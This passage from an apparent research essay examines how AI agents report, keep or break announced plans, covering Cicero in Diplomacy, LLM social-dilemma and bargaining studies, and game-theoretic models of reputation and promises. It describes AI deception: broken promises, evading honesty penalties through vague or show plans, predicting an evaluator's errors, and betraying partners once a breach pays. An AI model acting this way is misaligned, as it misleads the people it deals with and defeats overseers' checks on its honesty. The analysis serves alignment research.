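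The detector missed all promises about alliances. In one game, a person playing Italy agreed to work with Cicero's Turkey and then deceived it, but the detector had no specific move to check. The agreements that Park and colleagues describe, such as a non-aggression pact, are mostly of this broader kind. The low rate of broken commitments is therefore compatible with their examples, because it covers short-term promises about individual moves, which Cicero's planner computed and where one would expect Cicero to do best.

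Players suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke fewer commitments per message than they did. Knowing that a machine was playing may have made them warier, and its messages may have looked dishonest when they contradicted each other or were wrong about the board. Players were poor at spotting lies. Of the 162 messages between humans that the recipient took for a lie, the sender had marked only five as lies. People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other, marking about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to other people.

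Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero's talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". That is hard to reconcile with the finding that 92.9% of its messages fitted its plan, unless he means the talk of friendship and strategy that neither test covered.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether Cicero needed to send messages. They ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Those three gained an estimated 0.2 more supply centres when limited to messages about moves than when they sent random messages from old games, and the true difference could easily have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Copies of Cicero were harder to persuade than people were, so messages may matter more against humans. Still, Cicero's high scores in Meta's league are equally weak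 evidence that honest reports of its plans helped it win and that breaking its promises did.

The researchers logged 2,632 of Cicero's intents during its games with humans and used them to measure how often other players persuaded it to change its moves. Similar records could also show which of Cicero's 53 broken commitments to people were false when Cicero made them and which it abandoned later. Better training in sincerity could have prevented only those that were false when made.

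## What training on truthful reports rewards, and what models do

Cicero learned to base its messages on its plans by imitating human messages that researchers had labelled with likely orders. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. What the agent learns about honesty depends on which announcements lower its score.

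### Three training signals

Suppose an agent's score is its payoff in the game, minus a penalty $c$ whenever its announcements fail a test. As before, $m(t)$ is the plan it announces at time $t$, $p(t)$ is its current plan at that time, and $a$ is its final action. There is a possible test for each of the three standards of honesty:

- A *sincerity penalty* applies if $m(t) \ne p(t)$, where $p(t)$ is the plan the developer recorded when the agent sent the message.
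- A *keeping penalty* applies if $m(t) \ne a$.
- A *correction penalty* applies to each change of plan that the agent doesn't report while the listener can still react.

The comparison of these penalties below is analysis, not an experimental finding. In the Hold/Attack game, a trusting listener opens her border when she hears "I plan to hold". The speaker's score then depends on what it planned and what it did:

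| Penalty | Means "hold", then attacks without warning | Says "hold" while planning to attack, and attacks | Means "hold" and holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Sincerity | 6 | 6 − c | 4 |
| Keeping | 6 − c | 6 − c | 4 |
| Correction | 6 − c | 6 | 4 |

If $c$ is less than 2, attacking is the best choice under every penalty. If $c$ is more than 2, the best choice depends on the penalty. An agent facing only the sincerity penalty does best to announce its plan sincerely and then change it. An agent facing only the correction penalty does best to lie from the start, because it then has no change to report. Holding is the best choice under the keeping penalty, or under the sincerity and correction penalties together.

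The keeping penalty is also the easiest to apply, since the developer only needs to see the message and the action. But an agent can get around all three penalties.

### Scoring well and still misleading

The simplest way to avoid the penalties is to be vague. "I want peace between us" names no action, so a program can't compare it with a plan or a move. If the listener opens her border in response, the agent can attack and score 6 under any of the penalties. The program that counted Cicero's broken promises had a similar gap, because it missed promises of alliance. Such a gap only makes a count too low, but in training it would steer the agent towards the promises that the program misses.

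A sincerity penalty teaches an agent to make its messages and plans match, which it can do by changing either one. If saying "I plan to hold" is useful, the agent can adopt that plan, announce it, and drop it afterwards. Kavka argued that a person can't form an intention just to collect a reward for having it. A program that only has to write "hold" in a log doesn't have this difficulty. Each announcement would match the log, but the agent would have chosen the plan for the effect of announcing it.

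An agent can also sincerely plan to do something impossible. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies language-model agents that promise things their deployment doesn't let them do, such as acting after they have stopped running. The paper separates these promises from feasible ones that an agent later breaks. A penalty for insincere promises wouldn't apply to an impossible promise that the agent really planned to keep, but a penalty for unkept promises would.

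A keeping penalty teaches an agent to carry out the plans it announces, but also to announce only what it was going to do anyway. An agent could announce dozens of routine moves, carry out every one, and say nothing about the move that matters. A listener who relied on its excellent record might then trust it too much.

If the penalty for failing to report a change of plan covers only changes made before the listener acts, the agent can avoid it by putting off replanning until afterwards. If the developer instead rewards each correction, the agent can announce plans just to revise them.

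There is some evidence that training a model to admit one thing makes it more open about others. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to admit hidden aims when questioned, even when pressured in the prompt to conceal them. But a listener who doesn't know that a plan has changed has no particular reason to ask about it.

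Developers could also train a model's reporting separately from its actions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained models to write a confession after their main answer, and scored the confession's honesty separately from the answer's quality. The paper's own method puts an honest reporter in add-on weights that are inactive while the main model writes its answer, so training the reporter can't change how the main model behaves. If this method were used to report plans, it would keep the honesty score from training the main model to adopt plans for show, though the game's payoffs still might.

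### What honesty costs the agent and others

Keeping one's word can be harmful when circumstances change. In an example from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* by Shi and colleagues, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total, leaving everyone with nothing. One has announced a catch of 2, and the other two have announced 4 each. If all three keep their word, the lake collapses. If the first catches 1 instead, the lake survives and everyone gains. But if the first were an agent facing a penalty for breaking its word worth more than one fish, it would still catch 2 and let the lake collapse.

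A penalty for breaking one's word also makes threats more credible. In Chicken, an agent under this penalty can announce "I will stand firm" and expect the other player to give way. The announcement is honest by every standard, but the other player would be better off if the agent could back down.

A sincerity penalty restricts the agent less because the agent can still change its plan. But it rules out some useful announcements. For example, a hunter leaning towards rabbits would be penalized for saying "stag", even if saying it could bring about a joint stag hunt. With a correction penalty, the fisherman could announce the smaller catch and save the lake. But an agent that wanted to avoid sending corrections might stick to a poor plan or reveal its plans as late as possible.

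### Correct feedback can still produce the wrong agent

A developer who penalises insincerity has to know what the agent plans. Cicero's planner was a separate program whose output the developers could read. A language model may have no separate planner, and training can shape what it writes about its plan, just as it can shape any other text the model produces.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study a related problem with questions about facts. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the answer the agent considers most probable. The two can differ when the agent is mistaken. They prove that honest and truthful answers coincide in suitable environments for agents that know enough and reason well enough. This suggests rewarding true answers in the hope that the agent learns to report what it believes.

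Friedl and colleagues illustrate how this can go wrong with an AI that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. If every label in training is right, an agent that reports whether the code works gets full marks, but so does an "evaluation simulator", their term for an agent that predicts what the engineer would say. The two agents behave differently only later, when the code contains faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

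They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent with the highest possible score is an evaluation simulator, because predicting the mistakes raises the score. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, assuming the training method has no preference among agents that perform equally well in training.

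This impossibility result is about guarantees, not how often training goes wrong. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent instead of scoring only its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues mention getting the feedback from interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal calculations.

The argument seems to apply to plans too, although Friedl and colleagues don't extend it to them. One agent could learn to report its plan, and another to report whatever the developer's checker would accept as its plan. If the checker is always right in training, both agents score equally well. A keeping penalty has a similar weakness, even though actions are easier to see than plans. One agent could learn to keep its word always, and another to keep it only when somebody will find out whether it did. If somebody always finds out in training, these two agents also score equally well.

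### When winning pays more than honesty

The bargaining models in *Used Car Salesbots* faced no penalty for dishonesty, and they became less honest when trained for their own gain. A buyer and a seller haggled over ordinary goods such as a kilogram of rice, and the experimenters gave each a price limit. In every round, both sent a message and an offer at the same time. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. The gap between their limits was the gain they could share.

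*Used Car Salesbots* used two reinforcement learning methods to train a small language model, Qwen3-8B, and scored it only on its share of this gain. Training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the gap between the limits, and the buyer's honesty fell by 0.35 points on the judge's 0–4 scale. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the method, and the seller's honesty fell by up to 0.72 points. These figures come from negotiations in which the trained side knew both limits. When the seller was trained with one of the methods, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money.

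When one model learned to play both roles against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour and some deals fell through. When one side knew more than the other, the total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. In one pair of transcripts, the model's messages were about as bland after this training as before, but its offers went past the other side's limit. A penalty based only on the wording of messages could easily miss this change.

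This study tested honesty about price limits, which are fixed facts like Sally's ability, so the results don't show whether models would also lie more about their plans. In related work, *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when rewards that a program can check teach a model to make claims it can't support. It offers a way to test a reward for this problem before training, and a training schedule that avoids it. Its experiments used small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and grade-school maths.

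In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for deception to the reward for task success. They calculate the score after the conversation ends, because deception can build up over several turns and may not show in any one message. A language model acts as judge, and the system also tracks what the listener believes.

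Tracking the listener's beliefs could close some of the gaps described above. The agent would lose points for a vague "I want peace between us" if it left the listener expecting no attack. But the result would depend on whether the judge compared those beliefs with the agent's plan or with its action. In the Hold/Attack game, a listener who hears a sincere "I plan to hold" has a true belief about the speaker's current plan but may have a false one about its action. To penalise an attack that follows, the judge would have to compare the listener's belief about the action with what the speaker did.

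Training will still favour deception if the agent gains more from deceiving the listener than it loses to the penalty. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, the agent can also learn to exploit them, much as Friedl and colleagues describe.

### What models plan, announce and do

*When Agents Lie*, a July 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, shows where broken announcements begin in models that weren't specially trained to report their plans truthfully. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. In each round, the agents wrote private plans, announced their actions in turn and then chose privately what to do. Each agent saw the announcements made before its own.

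After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings went into the prompt for the next round. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the researchers ran every combination of game and group 20 times, which produced about 126,000 decisions. The prompts told every agent to maximise its own outcome, so the results may overstate how often the models would break their word under other instructions.

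The table covers groups in which all five agents were the same model. It shows the share of announcements that the agents broke and, in brackets, the share of those breaches where the announcement already contradicted the agent's private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: order cheap or expensive food and split the bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
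| El Farol Bar: go out or stay in, when the bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: catch fish from a lake that can collapse | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: one player must give something up or all lose | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods: pay into a shared fund or keep the money | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
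| Weakest Link: choose an effort level, when the lowest one sets the reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude in Weakest Link to 98.6% for Llama in El Farol Bar. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2, for example, broke between 15% and 97% of its announcements, depending on the game.

Some of this variation fits the tests of credibility. As in the stag hunt, a player in Weakest Link who expects everyone else to make full effort does best by making full effort too. "I will make full effort" is therefore self-committing, and the models broke the fewest announcements in this game. In the Diner's Dilemma, expensive food is worth 5 more to the person who orders it but adds only 1.2 to their share of the bill. "I will order cheap" is therefore neither self-committing nor self-signalling, and the models broke announcements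 at the highest average rate in this game.

An agent can break its announcement without taking advantage of anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 typically promised to order cheap food and then ordered expensive food, so every agent earned 2. Llama announced expensive food and ordered cheap food, and its groups averaged 2.99, just under the 3 that perfect cooperation would have earned. A listener who had noticed this habit could have predicted Llama's orders very well by reversing its announcements.

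### Honest announcements without better results

Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in each round after that. The agents ordered expensive food throughout and earned 2 each, but after the first round they mostly stopped promising to order cheaply.

Something similar happened when Claude and GPT-5.2 played together. At first, both promised cheap food and ordered expensive food about 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues report that by the fourth round both truthfully announced "expensive", and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4. The agents had become more predictable but no more cooperative, and everyone still earned exactly 2.

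This description fits some mixed groups better than others. When one GPT-5.2 announced first among four Claudes, it broke 21% of its announcements over the ten rounds and the Claudes broke 10% of theirs. When one Claude announced first among four GPT-5.2s, Claude broke 44% and the GPTs broke 66%, so many announcements in that group must still have been false after the fourth round.

In Public Goods, honesty can also come with more cooperation. In all-Claude groups, broken announcements fell from 100% to 8% over the ten rounds, and average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, compared with 7.50 under full cooperation. In all-GPT groups, broken announcements fell from 97% to 5%, but earnings ended at 5.03, almost exactly what agents get when nobody contributes.

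Llama did badly in the Diner's Dilemma when it was the only Llama in the group. Announcing first among four GPT-5.2s, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Among four Claudes, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. That explanation doesn't fit the all-Llama groups well, because those agents kept ordering cheap food even though the others announced expensive food. Llama may simply have tended to order cheap food, which lowers an agent's payoff when its companions order expensive food.

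### How much sincerity training could reach

Averaged over the six games and three models, agents broke 49% of their announcements. In about 39% of all announcements, the agent announced something that contradicted its private plan and then didn't do it. In another 10%, the announcement matched the plan, but the agent then did something else. So sincerity training could have prevented at most about four fifths of the broken announcements. That maximum was 93% for Llama, 74% for Claude and 65% for GPT-5.2.

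Sincerity training would also have changed some announcements that came true. In 22% of cases in El Farol Bar, Claude announced something other than its plan but then did what it had announced. These cases resemble that of the negotiator that lied about supporting its partner but ended up supporting it.

A sincerity penalty would have applied to very few of GPT-5.2's breaches in the Volunteer's Dilemma, because the model had planned very few of them. A keeping penalty would have applied to them all. GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements rose from 10% in the first round to between 31% and 38% from the fourth round on. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to leave the sacrifice to others once they had shown they were willing to make it. The strategy was unsuccessful, since these agents averaged −0.73 when each could have secured 0 by volunteering.

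The agents may not have changed their minds even in these cases. Their private plans included how they would react to the others' announcements, but the classification compared only the intended action with the announced one. For example, an agent might have planned to volunteer unless somebody else offered to, announced only that it would volunteer, and then stayed out after hearing an offer. It would have followed its plan, but the study would count this as a change made after an honest announcement.

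The experiment's prompts are another reason to doubt that the written plans drove the choices. The first prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Later prompts repeated the agent's plan, so an agent that acted on it might have been carrying out a real intention or just following the text in front of it.

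Training could make the written plans even less reliable. Suppose a developer penalised GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma whenever its announcement differed from its written plan. The model might learn to announce "expensive", but it could also learn to write "cheap", announce "cheap" and then order expensive food. The second habit would make nearly all of its planned breaches look like changes of mind, and the other diners would be no better off.

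### Announcements the model did not choose

Agents sometimes inherit promises they didn't make, for example when one takes over a negotiation from a person or another agent. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, an April 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, tested something close to this. In the prompt, the researchers told a model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and asked it to choose an action. The games were the same six as in the July study, but each lasted only one round. The researchers tested the possible combinations of announcements for groups of three, four and five, and took the most common of five answers as the model's decision.

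Behind the average of 56.6% broken announcements, rates ran from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

To find out who gained, Shi and colleagues sorted departures by their effect on the model and on the group, assuming that everyone else did as announced. The table gives how often models made each kind of departure when it was possible:

| Effect of the departure | How often models made it |
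|---|---|
| The model gains and the group is no worse off | 72.9% |
| The model gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The model gains nothing and the group benefits | 27.7% |
| Neither the model nor the group benefits | 19.3% |

The fisherman who catches 1 fish instead of 2 belongs in the first row. The models took such opportunities almost twice as often as ones that hurt the group. Penalizing every broken announcement would discourage both kinds of departure, including many that would have left the group no worse off.

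The researchers also had GPT-5.1 judge whether the models acknowledged departing from their announcements. In about 54% of 20,428 cases, the model's explanation ignored its announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the departure. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models break promises without showing any awareness of it, but their counts support this for only four of the nine models. The share of unacknowledged departures ranged from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano. The prompt asked only for a brief explanation, so a model may have considered its announcement without mentioning it.

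## What makes speakers keep or correct their announcements

During training, developers can penalise an agent for breaking its word. Once the agent is in use, the people and agents it deals with can also give it reasons to do what it announced. They can stop believing it, retaliate, or insist on a contract. Many people also keep promises when nobody could punish them for breaking them.

### What a broken announcement costs later

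Suppose the speaker in the Hold/Attack game will meet a series of listeners, each of whom knows whether it has kept its word. While they trust it, it gets 4 per meeting by holding. If it attacks an open border, it gets 6 once and then averages 3 per meeting, because later listeners don't believe it and fall back on the mixed equilibrium.

Write $g$ for the one-time gain from breaking an announcement, $\ell$ for the loss from distrust in each later meeting, and $\delta$ for the chance, after each meeting, that there will be another. The speaker does best to keep its word if

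$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\ell\ \ge\ g.$$

The fraction is the number of later meetings the speaker can expect. Here $g$ is 2 and $\ell$ is 1, so the speaker must expect at least two more meetings, which requires $\delta$ to be at least 2/3.

Listeners need to know only what the speaker said and did, not what it was planning. Breaking an announcement therefore harms the speaker's reputation equally whether the speaker lied or changed its mind, so this kind of reputation rewards speakers for keeping their word, not for being sincere. Listeners also have to recognise the speaker, which Cicero's opponents couldn't do from one game to the next.

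Listeners' trust in announcements can break down completely if everyone knows which meeting is the last. If it is the tenth, the speaker has no future trust to protect in that meeting, and the tenth listener won't believe an announcement that the speaker will hold. The speaker then has no future trust to protect in the ninth meeting either, because the tenth listener will distrust it whatever it does. The same reasoning applies to the eighth meeting and so on back to the first. This reasoning holds because the Hold/Attack game has only one equilibrium, so earlier meetings can't change how the two sides play in the last one.

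Rasmusen's (2005) textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, presents the best-known case, the Chainstore Paradox. A chain with shops in many towns threatens to start a price war against any competitor that opens nearby. In the last town, a price war would only cost the chain money, so the threat isn't credible there. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier town in turn, so the threat isn't credible anywhere.

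People seem to build reputations even in situations that will end. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explained this by assuming that players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. If a few speakers prefer to keep their word, the others can gain by being mistaken for them.

### Honest until the stakes are high

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies a listener who doesn't know the speaker's motives and can judge them only by the speaker's behaviour. A speaker becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so even a hostile speaker has a reason to be reliable for a time. Sobel also describes when the speaker benefits from exploiting its reputation.

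The mixture of speakers from the earlier example can illustrate this. Sixty per cent are steady and always hold, and 40% are opportunists who gain by attacking an open border. Each speaker meets five listeners in turn, and everybody knows there will be no sixth. A listener does best to open if the chance of attack is below two thirds. She should therefore open to any speaker with a clean record, even if she expects every opportunist to attack her. The table gives an opportunist's total payoff:

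| When the opportunist attacks | Equal stakes in all five meetings | Payoffs three times as large in the third meeting |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting | 18 | 24 |
| Third meeting | 20 | 32 |
| Fifth meeting | 22 | 30 |
| Never | 20 | 28 |

When every meeting has equal stakes, the opportunist keeps its word four times and attacks the fifth listener. If the third meeting matters more than twice as much as the others, it attacks at that meeting instead.

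The fifth listener learns nothing from four kept announcements about which kind of speaker she faces, because the opportunists kept theirs too, so she still has a 40% chance of being attacked. A long record is good evidence only if the speaker has already resisted temptations as large as the one it faces now.

### A reputation for honesty rather than for one action

A speaker could instead seek a reputation for always doing the same thing, such as holding. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) compares this with a reputation for doing whatever one announces, which leaves more room to adapt.

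In their main example, a firm deals with a long series of customers, each of whom comes once. On some days high quality is cheap to produce and on others it is expensive, but only the firm knows which. It announces the quality it intends to supply, and then the firm and the customer act at the same time. The firm's payoff comes first:

| | Customer trusts the firm | Customer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
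| High quality on a cheap day | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| High quality on an expensive day | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| Low quality on any day | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose high quality is cheap to supply on three days in four. A firm that protects a reputation for high quality must supply it every day, so its payoff averages 0.5. A firm that customers trust to keep its word can announce high quality on cheap days and low quality on expensive ones, which raises its average to 0.75.

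But the firm can't count on that result, because customers might suspect that anyone who announces high quality is an opportunist. An honest firm would then do better to announce low quality every day and supply it. It would always do what it announced, but customers would never see whether it supplies high quality after announcing it, and it would earn 0.

Fudenberg and colleagues found that a little uncertainty about what the firm can do removes this trap. A contractor may be too ill to do good work, or an inspection may force a firm to supply high quality. An honest firm must therefore sometimes make each possible announcement. Each time a customer doubts the firm and it keeps its word, later customers have more reason to think it honest, so their doubts can last for only a limited number of meetings. If each kind of constraint applies on 1% of days, a sufficiently patient firm in the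 example averages at least about 0.725 in every equilibrium.

Under further conditions, the result also holds when an honest firm sometimes can't do what it announced. Its reputation may then fall although it did nothing wrong, but a patient firm still does well if such failures are rare enough. This is encouraging for agents that must sometimes abandon a plan for good reasons. But customers in this model see only whether the firm kept its word, so a firm that often had good reasons to break it would look much like an opportunist.

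Reputation also can't replace every kind of commitment. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, study a speaker with private information whose only reason to be honest now is to be believed later. Such a speaker can do as well as one who can fully commit to a strategy only if the best strategy to commit to is honest.

### Retaliation among Diplomacy agents

Listeners can retaliate against a speaker as well as stop believing them. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind tested the effects of such retaliation in the game Diplomacy. Their agents negotiated in pairs about the next turn by simulating how the game might go under different agreements. Under one protocol, two agents could agree only to a peace pact, which barred each from attacking the other's units and supply centres. Under the other, they agreed on every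 move both would make.

At first the agreements were binding. Agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate. With peace pacts, the advantage was at most 56%.

The researchers then allowed agents to break agreements. A "simple deviator" made agreements and then chose its moves as if it had made none. A "conditional deviator" assumed that its partner would comply and looked for the best response. The same replanning leads the speaker in the Hold/Attack game to attack. Both kinds did better than agents that always complied, and conditional deviators won two or three times as often.

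Kramár and colleagues tested two defences against agents that break agreements. Some agents refused all further agreements with a player that had broken one. Others, called sanctioning agents, also tried to make that player lose. They maximised $V_i - V_j$ instead of $V_i$, where $V_i$ is their own chance of winning and $V_j$ is the deviator's. Refusing to negotiate greatly reduced the deviators' advantage. When sanctioning agents were in the majority, conditional deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents.

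A smarter deviator would choose its moment. The researchers therefore built one that kept its agreements until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds in games against six sanctioning agents, with these results:

| | Peace pacts | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements the deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
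| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn on which it first broke an agreement | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

This is close to the hostile speaker in Sobel's theory, who is reliable until a breach is worth more than its reputation. The deviator won more than half the games in which it broke an agreement, whereas an average player would win one in seven. Part of that success must come from breaking agreements when its rivals were already weak. Still, a partner could have learned little from its 99.8% record about the turn that decided the game.

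Sanctions also put the agents that impose them at a disadvantage, since an agent that is punishing a deviator is not doing all it can to win. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only near an equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might begin to break agreements themselves or leave the punishing to others. The researchers suggest that playing several games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

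The agents could also detect a breach with certainty, because each agreement specified which moves were allowed. A sanctioning agent would find it harder to tell whether a player had broken a promise such as "I'll have your back this year". The agents also did not distinguish a planned betrayal from a change of plan that both sides would have welcomed.

### Language models in repeated games

Language models may cooperate more after talking, even when nothing enforces what they said. In the 2026 study by Lorè and colleagues, small models that exchanged messages switched actions less often and cooperated more. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated in 42% of rounds without messages and 72% with them. The average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74, compared with 3 for constant cooperation. In the stag hunt, the share of rounds in which both chose the equivalent of "stag" rose from 56%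 to 83%.

The models weren't told how many rounds they would play, so they couldn't reason back from a known last round. The results are therefore compatible with concern for the future, but there are other explanations. Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents switched actions after every round, even in a game where one action was always better, so anything that broke this pattern would have looked like an improvement. The other two models, Gemma and Falcon, behaved less oddly without messages, and messages raised their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by only 9 to 11 percentage points.

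To find out why messages mattered, the researchers replayed past games with altered messages and calculated how likely each model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 points. Unrelated text about the colour of the sky and the number of sides of a square reduced it by 7, so part of the effect did not depend on what the partner had promised.

All four models responded to a message differently depending on what their partner had just done. For example, if its partner had just cooperated, Granite was less likely to repeat its action after a selfish message than after a cooperative one, but if its partner had just defected, it was more likely to. But since the study tracked whether the models repeated their actions, not whether they kept their announcements, it can't establish that a partner's record made the models' own words more reliable.

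### When lying itself is costly

Some speakers lose something by lying even if nobody retaliates. They may risk an audit, have to falsify documents, or dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a loss to the Crawford and Sobel model, in which a speaker like Sally wants to seem somewhat more able than she is.

Suppose that claiming an ability $x$ above the truth costs Sally $kx^2$, where $k$ measures how much she minds. Rayco expects her to exaggerate and subtracts the usual amount. She still exaggerates, because if she told the plain truth, Rayco would subtract from that too and underrate her. In equilibrium, what she gains by seeming slightly abler must equal the cost of the larger claim she needs:

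$$b = kx\left(1+\frac{dx}{d\theta}\right).$$

Here $b$ is her bias and $\theta$ is her ability. The exaggeration is zero for the least able and rises with ability towards $b/k$. The most able all make the highest claim the scale allows.

With a bias of 0.10 and $k=1$, nearly everyone with an ability below about 0.86 exaggerates by close to 0.10, and everyone above that claims 1. Rayco can work out almost everybody's ability, so its average loss falls from 0.031 to about 0.0002. Sally's average loss falls from 0.041 to about 0.02, even after including the penalty for her exaggerations. Her statements are less truthful than the vague ones she would make if lying carried no penalty, but they are far more informative.

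The language models that announced the true value plus their bias followed nearly the same pattern, though there is no evidence that a cost of lying was the reason. Kartik points out that credulous listeners can have a similar effect. If some listeners believe whatever they are told, an extreme exaggeration may lead them to do more than even the speaker wants.

Kartik's penalty for lying depends on the gap between what the speaker says and what she knows when she speaks. Applied to plans, it would act as a sincerity penalty and deter a negotiator from lying about its plan, but not from changing the plan afterwards. The listener is protected from such a change only if the negotiator dislikes breaking its word.

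### Why people keep promises

Experiments suggest that many people keep or correct their announcements. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had pairs of people play a trust game once, anonymously. If the first player stays out, each gets $5. If the first player trusts the second, the second can either keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or cooperate by choosing "Roll". Roll gives the second player $10 and the first a 5/6 chance of getting $12.

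When second players couldn't send messages, 44% chose Roll. When they could write whatever they liked, 67% did. The share of pairs in which the first player trusted and the second chose Roll rose from 20% to 50%. In another version, where each player got $7 if the first stayed out, messages raised the share choosing Roll from 25% to 49%. Letting the first player write instead of the second made no significant difference.

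Across the two versions, 79% of those who promised or said they intended to Roll chose Roll, compared with 33% of the rest. Some of that gap probably arose because people already inclined to Roll were more likely to promise. In Charness's earlier prisoner's dilemma, where speakers could only tick a box, about one in ten kept their word, so the form of the message and the game matter.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by *guilt aversion*, the idea that people dislike giving others less than they expect. Let $\tau$ be how likely the second player believes the first thinks Roll is, and let $\gamma$ be the second player's sensitivity to guilt. Keeping the $14 is then worth $14-10\gamma\tau$, so the second player prefers Roll if

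$$\gamma\tau > 0.4.$$

If the first player believes a promise, $\tau$ rises and breaking the promise becomes more painful. As the theory predicts, second players who chose Roll thought first players expected it more than second players who didn't choose it thought. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment so that even the experimenters couldn't connect people with their choices. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, so fear of an onlooker's disapproval doesn't explain them.

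However, people might keep promises simply because they promised. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated this from guilt about expectations by switching partners. Pairs of students in Jena exchanged messages, and then a random draw made one of them the decider, who had the same choice between €14 and Roll. Half the deciders got a new partner and could read what someone else had promised that partner. The partners didn't know whether they had been switched, so a promise should have raised their expectations equally either way.

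| Decider's situation | What the decider thought the partner expected, from 0 (certainly not Roll) to 1 (certainly Roll) | Share choosing Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Had promised this partner | 0.80 | 73% |
| Had promised someone else; new partner had a promise from another student | 0.76 | 54% |
| Had promised someone else; new partner had no promise | 0.62 | 52% |
| Had promised nothing; same partner | 0.60 | 52% |

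Deciders kept their own promises much more often than they honoured another student's, although they thought the partner's expectations were similar in both cases. Raising those expectations from 0.62 to 0.76 made almost no difference to their choices. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their word. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation*, likewise report that people feel bound by their promises whatever the other person expects, though they identify two further motives.

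The conclusion may not apply to every announcement. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020) argue in *Promises and Partner-Switch* that Vanberg tested informal agreements, because both students could make promises before either knew who would decide. An agent that reports its plan usually gets no promise in return.

Vanberg's results also help to separate a dislike of insincerity from a dislike of not delivering. The students had already sent their messages when they chose, so their choice couldn't make the messages more sincere. Promisers who were given a new partner chose Roll about as often as students who had promised nothing. If they had simply planned to choose Roll and said so truthfully, the change of partner should have made little difference. This suggests that people dislike letting down the person they promised, though the evidence isn't conclusive, because some may have planned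 to cooperate only with the person they were talking to.

Even so, 27% of the students broke a promise to the same partner for €4. A listener in the Hold/Attack game could tolerate that rate, which is well below her limit of two thirds, but not if a needless risk hurt her more than needless caution. Training an agent to be sincere would also reproduce only the aversion to lying in Kartik's model, not the students' reluctance to break a promise.

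### Contracts

A contract can change the payoffs directly. Suppose the speaker in the Hold/Attack game agrees to give the listener 4 of its own points if it attacks after saying "I plan to hold". Attacking an open border would then leave the speaker with 2 points instead of 6, so it holds. The listener opens, and each gets 4. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell have proposed contracts like this for learning agents, which voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward.

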